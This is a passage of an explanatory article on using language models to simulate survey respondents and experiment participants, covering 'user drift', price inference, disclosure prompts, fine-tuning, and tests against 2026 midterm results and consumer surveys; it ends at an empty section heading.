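Simulation seems to avoid a problem with real visitors, who can't see one banner and then respond to the other as if they hadn't. A researcher can give the model the same persona prompt twice, once with each banner. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, point out that this allows comparisons that are impossible with people. The comparison is fair only if the model simulates the same kind of person both times, but the banner can affect how the model fills in traits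 the prompt leaves unstated. For example, an offer for members may lead the model to simulate somebody who already shops there.

### What a price implies

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025, first released in 2023) found this problem when they simulated grocery shopping. They picked 40 products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a rival brand cost, and how many days remained before the product expired.

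All three numbers rose with the stated price. These would be reasonable guesses in a real shop, since expensive cola suggests an expensive shop and very cheap yogurt may be about to expire. They are a problem in an experiment because the researchers meant to change only one price, but the model also changed its assumptions about the shop, the customer's past and the yogurt.

Gui and Toubia then asked whether the customer would buy the product. For comparison, they recruited 1,000 Americans and kept 991 after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each person saw all 40 products, each at a random price. The share of people willing to buy fell as the price rose, as economists would expect. Among the model's simulated customers, the share rose at first and then fell, so low prices put them off as well as high ones. The curve kept this shape when the researchers left out the price of zero.

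The inferred facts could explain the curve, though Gui and Toubia didn't show that these particular inferences caused it. A low price is less attractive if rival brands are also cheap and the product is about to expire, and a high price is less of a deterrent if everything else costs more too. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, got the same kind of curve from GPT-4o and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. The model tended to treat a price of zero as a mistake and decline to buy, which is also an inference from the price, but about the situation rather than the customer.

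### Observing a price and setting one

Let D be the price and Y whether the customer buys. P(Y | D) is the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be D. P(Y | do(D)) is the chance of a purchase when somebody sets the price to D, regardless of other circumstances. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

In hotel booking records, for example, high prices go with full rooms because hotels charge most in the holiday season, when they are nearly full. But a hotel that doubled its prices in a quiet February would not fill up.

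Gui and Toubia express the difference with a simple equation:

Y = βD + U

Here β is the effect of the price and U is everything else that affects purchases. Someone who only compares purchases at different prices will estimate

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

where the covariance, Cov(U, D), measures how far the price and the other influences rise and fall together. Setting prices at random makes it zero. In the hotel's records it is positive, because demand and prices both peak in summer, and it can be large enough to hide a negative β.

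Most training text is closer to the hotel's records than to an experiment. People write about prices that shops chose, news they decided to read and doctors they picked, so a model that predicted this text perfectly would tend to give P(Y | D). A more representative corpus would reduce the overrepresentation of prolific writers but wouldn't solve this problem, because even a perfect cross-section of the public would contain people who choose what they read and where they shop.

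Gui and Toubia also prove that if a researcher uses the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers, no model can get both right. For example, "Would you buy this at $4?" could be about a price that happens to be $4 or one that an experimenter set. The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't imply that simulated experiments must fail. A model that treated every such prompt as part of an experiment would be wrong only when someone meant the other question.

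### How the condition changes the person

Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the simulated person. They use the term "user drift" for a change in that person's unstated traits caused by the experimental condition given to the model. In one of their examples, a researcher compares two AI health coaches using a persona prompt that describes a 30-year-old man. One coach talks about exercise in technical terms, and the model continues the conversation as a serious athlete. The other coach talks more generally, and the model continues as someone less active. When the researcher then asks the man how satisfied he is, the answers for the two coaches come from different simulated people.

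Let L be the traits in the prompt, X all the person's traits, A the condition and Y the answer. In a real experiment with random assignment, the average answer under condition a is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

The simulated average is

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX

The only difference is in the last factor. P(X | L) describes a population that is the same in both conditions, while P(X | A = a, L) can change with the condition. The model is again simulating a mixture of speakers, but the context now includes the condition. A real man was or wasn't an athlete before he met the coach, but whether the simulated man is an athlete can depend on what the coach said.

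Made-up numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose 30 percent of men who fit the prompt are serious athletes, athletes are harder to please, and the technical coach is better for everyone:

| | Satisfied with technical coach | Satisfied with general coach |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 50% | 40% |
| Other men | 80% | 70% |
| Real population (30% athletes in both conditions) | 71% | 61% |
| Simulated population (80% athletes with the technical coach, 10% with the general one) | 56% | 67% |

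A real experiment would find that the technical coach satisfies 10 points more of the men. The simulation finds that it satisfies 11 points fewer, even though the model is right about how each kind of man would react to each coach. Lin and colleagues write the relationship as

true effect = observed effect − selection bias

Selection bias is the part of the difference between the two conditions that comes only from having different people in them. Here it is −21 points, so subtracting it from the total difference of −11 points leaves a treatment effect of 10 points.

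Their formula defines the true effect as the effect in an equal mix of the two simulated populations, which in this example would be 45 percent athletes rather than 30. That makes no difference here because the technical coach's advantage is the same for everyone. If athletes preferred one coach and other men preferred the other, a researcher could remove all the drift and still get the wrong answer, because the same unrepresentative group of men would be judging both coaches.

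### Asking about traits that can't change

A researcher cannot observe all of a simulated person's traits but can ask about some of them. Lin and colleagues borrow a tool from epidemiology called a negative control outcome, an outcome that the condition cannot affect but that can reveal a difference between the groups. Talking to a health coach can't change anyone's race, so if simulated people report different races after talking to different coaches, the model is simulating different people.

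To measure the change, they use total variation distance, here the share of answers that would have to change for the two conditions to match:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

The sum is over the possible answers z. For example, if the simulated people are 60 percent White, 20 percent Black and 20 percent Hispanic in one condition, and 80, 10 and 10 percent in the other, the distance is ½ × (20 + 10 + 10), or 20 percentage points.

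Chance alone produces some distance between conditions. If a persona answers a yes-or-no question at random with even odds in both conditions, the expected distance is about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five. Kutzner and colleagues therefore want researchers to run the same condition twice and see how much the answers differ before interpreting any difference between conditions.

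Lin and colleagues tested for drift in two kinds of study. One was a survey about immigration, using 100 personas that stated only age and sex. Each simulated person first read either a statement that border security should be a top concern or one about immigrants' contribution to the economy. The main question was whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority for the federal government. The researchers also asked about citizenship, race, party, ideology and five other political priorities, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another.

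The other kind of study tested recommendations. A simulated person asked an AI assistant for a book or film, and the researchers had told the assistant to be either positive or negative about one title. After several turns of conversation, the simulated person rated how likely they were to read or watch it.

The researchers ran each persona 30 times in each condition, on two versions of Qwen3-30B and on GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-3-4B. They tested a sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, with only 10 personas and five runs because of the computing cost. Drift was substantial across models and datasets, but its size varied a lot in the recommendation studies.

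Of these controls, race and citizenship are safer than ideology and worry about terrorism. A statement about border security can't change a real person's race, but it might slightly change how conservative or how worried about terrorism that person claims to be, so a difference in those answers could be ordinary persuasion. However, race and citizenship reveal drift only if the traits that changed are related to them. For books, some models' demographic answers hardly differed between conditions.

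Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. In the film study, the two models they considered weakest, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little. These models were also the worst at repeating the traits in their persona prompts after a conversation about books. But Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the immigration survey, so it is far from clear that more capable models drift more.

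All six models had been post-trained. According to the theory, drift comes from learning to predict observational text, so base models should show it too. Testing this would require running the same conditions on a base model.

### Adding traits to the persona

If drift happens in the traits a prompt leaves open, the obvious remedy is to state more of them. Lin and colleagues do this in rounds. After each condition, they ask the simulated person a question such as "Which region do you live in?" They pool the answers from both conditions, pick one at random for each persona and add it to that persona's prompt. Then they rerun both conditions with the added fact and check whether the control answers have moved closer together.

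They began with region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance, followed by 20 questions written for the study. For immigration, these included which cable news network the person watched and whether they worked in an industry that often employs immigrants.

In the immigration survey, the first few demographic facts increased drift for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Adding religion reduced it, and the targeted questions reduced it further before it levelled off. For recommendations, drift clearly fell for Gemma-4-31B on both books and films but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects also changed during the early rounds and then stabilised, as expected if drift had been distorting them.

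A stable estimate can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues measured whether the simulated people stayed the same but not whether the effects matched those in a human experiment. The model also generates the added facts, so they reflect the population it learned. With Gemma-4-31B, some traits of the whole simulated population shifted over the rounds, even as the two conditions became more alike.

Using some of the targeted questions may also remove some of the real effect along with the drift. One asks how immigration affects the local economy, which is close to what one of the statements is meant to persuade people about. Fixing that opinion in the prompt may make the simulated person harder to persuade.

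Gui and Toubia are more sceptical of adding detail. Giving their simulated customers demographic traits improved the demand curve but didn't fix it. They then told 500 simulated customers that a rival brand cost $8.26, the Coca-Cola's regular price. The customers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused if it cost a cent more. Real shoppers don't always notice a rival brand's price, but a fact in a prompt is hard to overlook. Psychologists call this exaggerated attention to whatever has been mentioned "focalism".

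After real shoppers make their decisions, an analyst can adjust for their income without affecting what they did. In a simulation, the analyst has to make that adjustment in the prompt before the purchase, which can change the decision.

In another test, Gui and Toubia used real traits of people in the Twin-2K-500 panel, who had also answered the pricing questions. They added the traits in stages and compared the model's purchase rates with the panel's. An error of 0.10 means the model was off by 10 percentage points on average.

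| Traits in the persona prompt | Number of traits | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus how easily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Plus two measures of patience | 17 | 0.099 |
| Plus aversion to risk | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus aversion to losses, financial literacy and numeracy | 21 | 0.171 |
| Plus four more traits, ending with environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
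| Plus the "Big Five" personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

One well-chosen trait more than halved the error, and most of the traits added later raised it again. The researchers added the traits in only one order, so we can't tell from the table what each would do alone. Still, the result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that relevance matters more than quantity. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop adding traits, because Gui and Toubia could identify the best stage only by comparing the model with real customers.

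### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy, which is to tell the model that the price is random. Researchers normally keep participants blind to the design of an experiment, because people who know what is being tested may change their behaviour, and most simulations copy this practice. But when the prompt doesn't say that the price is random, it is reasonable for the model to infer other details from it.

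Their alternative prompt tells the model that it is an expert in predicting customer behaviour, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer doesn't know this. If the model uses that information properly, it should no longer infer anything about the shop or the customer from the price. For GPT-4o-mini, this prompt reduced the average error in purchase rates from 0.532 to 0.397. Every OpenAI model they tested improved, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent.

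These errors are still very large. Someone who guessed 50 percent for every product and price would never be off by more than 0.5, so the blind model did worse than guessing with no information.

The prompt also changed the model's role from playing a customer to predicting one. Models often describe a group's answers better than they simulate them, so the new role might account for some of the gain. But disclosing the random prices can help without this change. When Kong and colleagues did so while still addressing GPT-4o as a participant, its demand curve sloped downwards, from nearly 100 percent at the lowest prices to about 40 percent at the highest. In its written reasoning, the model now treated a price of zero as a free product.

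Gui and Toubia also combined disclosure with fine-tuning (further training on the human answers). They divided the products into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. In some versions, they added 10,000 Amazon purchase records to the training data.

| Training data | Blind prompt at test | Disclosure at test |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers, blind prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
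| Survey answers, with disclosure | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records, blind prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records, with disclosure | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Among the fine-tuned models, disclosure in both training and testing gave the lowest error, 0.113. But fine-tuning with blind prompts had already achieved 95 percent of the total improvement, bringing the error down to 0.134. Most of the improvement therefore came from real customers' answers, which a company simulating a new experiment may not have. The 15-trait persona had an even lower error, 0.097, though with a different human sample, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The case for disclosure over a well-chosen trait is weaker than Gui and Toubia's conclusion suggests.

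The Amazon records are the closest thing here to a direct test of whether observational training data distorts a simulated experiment. Adding them raised the blind model's error from 0.134 to 0.233, and disclosure removed most of that increase. But the records included only purchases, not cases where someone looked at a product and left, so the model may simply have learned to predict purchases more often. That would be a cruder mistake than confusing P(Y | D) with P(Y | do(D)).

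Disclosure isn't enough for every experiment. Kong and colleagues also simulated a crowdfunding game in which investors can't tell good inventions from bad ones. In one condition, inventors decide whether to promise investors a bonus, paid if the project fails to attract enough funding. In the other, the computer assigns bonuses at random. With human players, good inventions get funded more often when inventors choose, because the promise is riskier for someone with a bad invention and so signals quality.

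GPT-4o produced the opposite result, and describing both conditions in the prompt didn't help. Its simulated investors treated the bonus as extra money and drew no conclusion from it about the invention. The effect went in the same direction as in the human experiment only after the researchers told the model to calculate probabilities with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, and then compare the expected payoffs. Presumably few human players do this, so the simulation may have reached the right result through different reasoning. In a new experiment, telling the model how to reason also risks building in the explanation the experiment is meant to test. Newer reasoning models, such as GPT-5, often needed less guidance but still benefited from a description of the experiment's design.

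Even in simple cases, disclosure only stops the model from inferring things about the person from the condition. It can't correct P(X | L), the mix of people the model starts with. It might also lead the model to infer what the researchers hope to find, which blinding is meant to prevent in human participants.

### How well simulated experiments predict real ones

Given all this, some simulated experiments do surprisingly well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples. The experiments had 105,165 participants in total and measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation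 was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it.

GPT-4's estimates of the sizes of the effects were much less accurate. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, covered almost 120,000 participants. According to Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4's estimates in that version were about twice the real effects, and averaging them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A correlation doesn't reveal such overestimates, because it stays the same if every estimate doubles.

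User drift can produce this pattern. Suppose a statement about border security makes people in both parties 5 points more likely to call illegal immigration a high priority than the opposing statement does. Suppose also that Republicans are 50 points more likely than Democrats to call it a high priority, and that the model simulates 55 percent Republicans after the first statement but 45 percent after the opposing one. The extra Republicans add another 5 points, so the simulated effect is 10 points, twice the real one and in the right direction. People tend to read arguments they already agree with, so drift should often exaggerate persuasion without reversing it. In experiments on prices or health coaches, drift can push the estimate in the opposite direction from the real effect.

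Post-trained models' tendency to give the most common answer could also inflate effects, just as it can exaggerate differences between groups. If a message raised support from just under half to just over half, the simulation could show everyone switching from opposition to support. Researchers could distinguish this explanation from drift by asking negative control questions in the same 70 experiments. The simulated people's race or citizenship would change between conditions if they had drifted, but not if the model were only giving the most common answer.

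Other replications show similar strengths and weaknesses. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. It reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as a message that works on women but not men. It also produced significant effects in some experiments where people had shown none. Gui and Toubia cite a test of 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations replicated only about half the effects.

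*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78 percent accuracy, but was less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Bigger models seem to do better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen failed to replicate six of nine laboratory experiments from operations management, while the 72-billion-parameter version replicated seven.

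The largest recent test is less encouraging. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small commercial models simulated each participant from a profile. Li and Ji scored the models' individual answers and estimated effects, and compared them with two kinds of regression.

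| | Average error in answers (points out of 100) | Average error in effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models were nearly as good as the regressions at predicting answers but about twice as bad at predicting effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human answers, but that doesn't explain why the gap was so much wider for effects. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

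A researcher without experimental results might choose the prompt that best reproduces ordinary survey answers. Li and Ji tried this using only the people who had seen no message. The prompt chosen this way included examples from similar respondents, and it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that asked the model to reason from a psychological theory made the estimates more accurate in 8 of 9, but this method wouldn't reliably have chosen it.

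This is a serious problem for anyone who validates a simulation against a survey and then uses it to test messages. In the health coach example, a researcher could find the satisfaction scores plausible for both coaches and still draw the wrong conclusion from the difference between them.

The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or which policies they supported. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more reliably than real people did. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with taking action. In one model's answers the correlation was 0.39, and the prompt based on psychological theory raised it to 0.75. When Li and Ji rewrote the messages to argue the opposite, the simulated effects on beliefs generally moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed no clear pattern.

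Because simulated effect sizes are unreliable, some researchers suggest using simulations only to rank messages, then testing the best ones on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that these rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparisons with human data can show how coarse. A simulation might distinguish a strong message from a useless one but put two good messages in the wrong order. Kutzner and colleagues recommend limiting claims to rough effect sizes, which are enough to rule out weak messages before an expensive trial.

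van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, suggest keeping the human experiment and using a model's predictions to make its estimates more precise. The researchers still assign real people to the conditions at random, and those people keep their age, race and history whichever message they read.

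## Tests in elections and consumer research

People who buy simulated survey answers usually want to predict an outcome, such as who wins an election or whether a new toothpaste sells. Most tests of silicon samples compare them with another survey rather than with the actual outcome, and that survey may also be wrong.

### Fourteen Senate races

Past elections make poor tests because their results may be in a model's training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by using simulated polls that Morris, Leff and Enns finalized five weeks before the US midterms of November 2026. The polls covered 14 competitive races.

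The team drew 1,000 personas per state from a table that divides the population into 21 million combinations of traits. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The team adapted this method from its earlier national pipeline, in which each prompt stated a persona's demographic traits, party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.

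| | Simulated polls | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

If a poll has the Democrat ahead by 2 points and the Democrat wins by 6, its error in the margin is 4 points. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average of these errors squared, so large misses count for more.

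The simulated polls were slightly less accurate than the polling averages. Removing each method's average lean would leave errors of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulations and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polling averages. The 14 races shared a national swing, so they aren't independent tests, and the returns were preliminary.

Matching the polls' accuracy is a fairly low standard. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, reports that the polls correctly anticipated a Democratic wave but not its size. Accuracy also varied widely among pollsters. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, reports that the final New York Times/Siena polls missed the margin by an average of 2.10 points in six toss-up Senate races, while Emerson's missed by an average of 7.15 points in the four it polled.

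The model erred towards Republicans, whereas one that simply reproduced the left lean of open training corpora should have erred towards Democrats. This is weak evidence against the model having learned a left-leaning population, because the team had tied the personas to the result of the 2024 election, which Donald Trump won. The human polls also leaned too Republican. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames most of their error on wrong assumptions about who would vote.

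The simulations usually got the direction of differences between voter groups right but understated their size. They did worst for young people, independents who leaned towards neither party and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These people's votes are hard to predict from a profile, so the model has to rely more on what it has learned.

After the midterms, Verasight advertised that the final national polls using its human data had come within about 2 points of the House vote. Verasight benefits when simulations perform poorly, but it had committed to the simulated polls in advance, which left it less room to choose a flattering comparison.

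### The House vote

A second midterm study erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People* (2026), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, mostly at the University of Amsterdam, gave personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The model then answered questions about turnout and candidates in stages based on a theory of how people answer surveys. The researchers adjusted the answers to match the population and estimated the national House vote from one week of simulated interviews.

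Their simulation put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, 10 points more than the polling average of 8.7. Ten days after the election, Morris reported that Democrats were on track to win the House vote by about 14 points. Compared with that margin, the simulation was about 5 points too high and the polling average about 5 points too low.

This shows why a gap between a simulation and a survey isn't necessarily the simulation's error. It doesn't make the simulation as good as the polls, since a method with a strong left lean will sometimes look accurate when the polls underestimate Democrats.

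Jonaitis and colleagues found that personas with the added detail favoured Democrats more than personas with only demographic traits. Li and colleagues found the same shift when models wrote biographies for the 2024 election. The personas that read news also favoured Democrats more than those that didn't, though that difference was very uncertain.

One simulation of the 2026 midterms leaned too Republican and another too Democratic. Although they covered different offices and used different methods, a single slant in the training text can't easily explain both errors. How researchers build the personas can evidently matter as much as the direction of that slant.

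### Replies from companies that sell simulated polls

Critics and sellers had argued about these methods before the midterms. In April 2026, the election forecaster Nate Silver's website published *AI polls are fake polls*. The article put the criticisms to one seller, Electric Twin, and reviewed what the founders of another, Aaru, had told other outlets. Silver's site publishes forecasts based on human polls, so it isn't neutral either.

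Aaru's cofounder Ned Koh had told CNBC that the company could predict behaviour more accurately than its clients could by talking to their own customers. The day before the 2024 election, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. Cameron Fink, the other cofounder, told Semafor after the election that he was satisfied because the results were "within margin of error". A margin of error measures the chance variation from interviewing a random sample of people, so it doesn't apply to a simulation done without interviews. Aaru's national forecast was not unusual, though. It gave Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning, and Nate Silver's model gave her 48.2 percent on the same day.

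According to *AI polls are fake polls*, a report by Aaru and the consulting firm EY gives two cases where a simulated estimate was closer to a real-world benchmark than a survey was. These cases would be the right kind of comparison, but Aaru hadn't made either prediction in advance.

Ben Warner, a cofounder of Electric Twin, replied to the academic studies. He argued that academics' failure to make the method work doesn't show that a company investing much more time and money will fail. Electric Twin uses its customers' own data about their audiences and averages predictions from several models and prompts. Warner shared a comparison in which the company's system beat a method from an academic paper. Verasight tried something similar with GPT and Claude models, and the error hardly changed, but a test with only two models is weak evidence about Electric Twin's system. Warner also conceded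 that other data probably wouldn't predict a person's vote better than asking them, and recommended his system for tasks such as modelling turnout.

### Ranking products nobody could buy

The best-known favourable result in consumer research is by Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They work at PyMC Labs, which could sell the method, and Colgate-Palmolive, which could use it to save money on consumer panels.

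The researchers used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had evaluated ideas for personal-care products. Each survey covered one idea, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each participant's demographic traits and the slide describing the product.

When GPT-4o had to pick a number, it usually chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, although most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had it write a short reaction and converted the text into ratings:

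1. Another model turned the reaction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Software measured how similar this list was to the lists for five reference statements, one for each rating.
3. It subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then rescaled the results into probabilities.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.60 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, which become probabilities of 0, 7, 20, 40 and 33 percent. The reaction's average rating is then 4.0. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

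| How GPT-4o gave its rating | Score for ranking products | Similarity of the spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a number | 80% | 0.26 |
| Wrote a reaction, then rated it | 85% | 0.72 |
| Wrote a reaction, which software compared with reference statements | 90% | 0.88 |

The 90 percent is a ratio of two correlations. The researchers split each survey's participants into random halves and calculated how well the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. They then calculated how well the simulated averages correlated with those from one human half, and divided that correlation by the first. If the two human halves correlated at 0.70, for example, a score of 90 percent would mean that the simulated averages correlated with those from one half at 0.63.

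The 90 percent score therefore measures how well the simulation reproduced which products people liked more, not the share of answers that were right or how well the model matched individual people. Scores can exceed 100 percent because chance affects both human halves. If the halves correlated at 0.70, a method that predicted every product's true average exactly would correlate with either half at √0.70, or about 0.84, and score about 120 percent.

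The study also didn't test predictions of actual purchases. Its surveys asked people how likely they were to buy hypothetical products, and the model simulated their answers. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated consumers can't fully capture influences on real purchases, such as budgets and marketing. The team also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on others.

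Some of the ranking ability seems real. A conventional statistical classifier trained on half the surveys scored 65 percent on the other half, compared with 88 percent for the reference-statement method.

In another test, the researchers removed all demographic traits from Gemini's prompts. The spread of its ratings became more like people's, with similarity rising from 0.80 to 0.91, and its average rating matched theirs. But its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent, because it rated nearly everything highly. A company that checked only the spread of ratings would have picked the worse method for choosing a product.

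Maier and colleagues suggest that the method worked because the training text contains many reviews and forum discussions of such products. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training text. Even if they are right, reviewers may not be typical customers, because skewed training text can still produce the right ranking.

### Coffee drinkers

Verasight's test of coffee drinkers appears to contradict the Colgate-Palmolive result. Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, surveyed 1,519 Americans about coffee and had GPT-5 answer as each respondent, given that person's demographic and political traits. The simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 19.8 points.

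| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |
| Have heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |

Giving every persona the most common answer could explain much of the first two errors, but not the third, since most people hadn't bought coffee from Dunkin'. People who don't buy a brand probably write about it less, so skewed training text is one possible cause. Another is that post-training taught GPT-5 to give agreeable answers. Testing the base model could help distinguish these two causes.

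The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Morris and Leff measured percentages, while the 90 percent score measures ranking. Morris and Leff also had the model choose one answer from a list. When the Colgate-Palmolive study used a similar method, GPT-4o's ratings had a reasonable ranking but a poor spread.

Adding people's other answers about coffee cut the error on a question about Starbucks' prices from 20 points to 9, and the error on preferences among imaginary autumn drinks from 18 to 11. Morris and Leff describe the second improvement as exactly 50 percent, but it is about 39 percent. Despite its title, the study compared the model with survey answers, not with sales or observed behaviour. Verasight's commercial interest is the opposite of PyMC Labs'.

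### A more elaborate pipeline

Verasight's June 2026 national pipeline is a fairer test of what the companies sell. Morris and colleagues took 1,000 people from US census data and assigned them political attitudes using statistical models trained on about 15,000 interviews. The team estimates that collecting those interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000. GPT-5.4 then gave probabilities for each person's answers to 16 questions.

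The average error was 6.6 points. It was 1.8 on the vote for Congress and 2.1 on approval of Trump, close to what another survey of 1,000 people would produce by chance. But it was 10.1 on willingness to consider a third-party candidate, 11.0 on a federal budget question and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7.

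The benchmark came from the same pool of interviews that supplied the political attitudes, so the test measured agreement with Verasight's own surveys. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in Trump approval and the congressional vote. The model therefore received most of the information it needed to predict those two answers.

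It also had help from the prompt, which specified that people should say "don't know" 2 to 5 percent of the time on familiar political questions and 18 to 35 percent of the time on obscure policies. The researchers thus supplied their own estimate of indifference, one of the opinions that found text is most likely to leave out.

In Verasight's test, the simulated parties were closer together than the real ones, the reverse of what Shor and colleagues and Pew found. One likely reason is that Verasight asked for probabilities, so a simulated Republican could be 75 percent likely to support something instead of either supporting it or not. If so, the gap between simulated parties depends partly on how researchers collect the answers, which makes it poor evidence about the training text.

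### When the polls are already in the text

Thousands of published polls on Trump's approval were available as training text. Suppose 60 percent of the people who write about a president approve of him, but news reports in the same corpus put public approval at 46 percent. A model that answers 46 percent may have learned the reported figure without accurately learning the mix of writers. If so, its accuracy on this question is no reason to trust it on one that nobody has polled.

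Current polls can also reach a model through the prompt or a web search. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, an informal test on a political blog, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read polls and betting markets before predicting the Senate result. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win control. Without those sources, six predicted a Republican win. The test used no personas, but most of the chatbots evidently relied on the information they looked up.

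They can pick up false polls the same way. The firm Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had fabricated survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the firm had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. FiftyPlusOne excludes simulated polls from its averages, partly because simulations that learn from polls could create a feedback loop if polling averages then included them (*Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, 2026). Morris, who co-wrote the Verasight reports, also writes for FiftyPlusOne, so Verasight and FiftyPlusOne aren't independent critics.

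Access to polls doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examines existing data on daily predictions from nine model setups during the 2024 campaign. The models were asked for percentages directly, without personas. All nine setups overestimated Harris's favourability compared with five polls. The typical estimate was about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points too high, and internet access didn't reliably help.

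To find out whether a simulation adds anything, researchers can compare it with a simple forecast from the same information, such as the latest published poll or each party's past voting pattern applied to the state. Matching that forecast wouldn't show that the model had learned a representative mix of people. Ratings of hypothetical toothpastes are a better test in this respect than presidential approval, because no published poll reports those ratings.

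The Senate test dealt with only part of this problem. Its model couldn't have had access to the results, but it may have had access to earlier polls of the same races. Verasight also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, whose results were unpublished when Verasight released its Senate report. Any of those questions that other pollsters haven't asked will give a cleaner comparison, although with survey answers rather than an election result.

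## Attempts to correct the mismatch

Researchers can try to correct a silicon sample by changing which people the model simulates, retraining the model on real answers, or adjusting the final estimate. Whether a correction works can also suggest where the error came from. Matching profiles to the census does little to correct views that are over-represented within each group, so newer methods choose people by characteristics more closely related to their views.

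### Choosing whom to simulate

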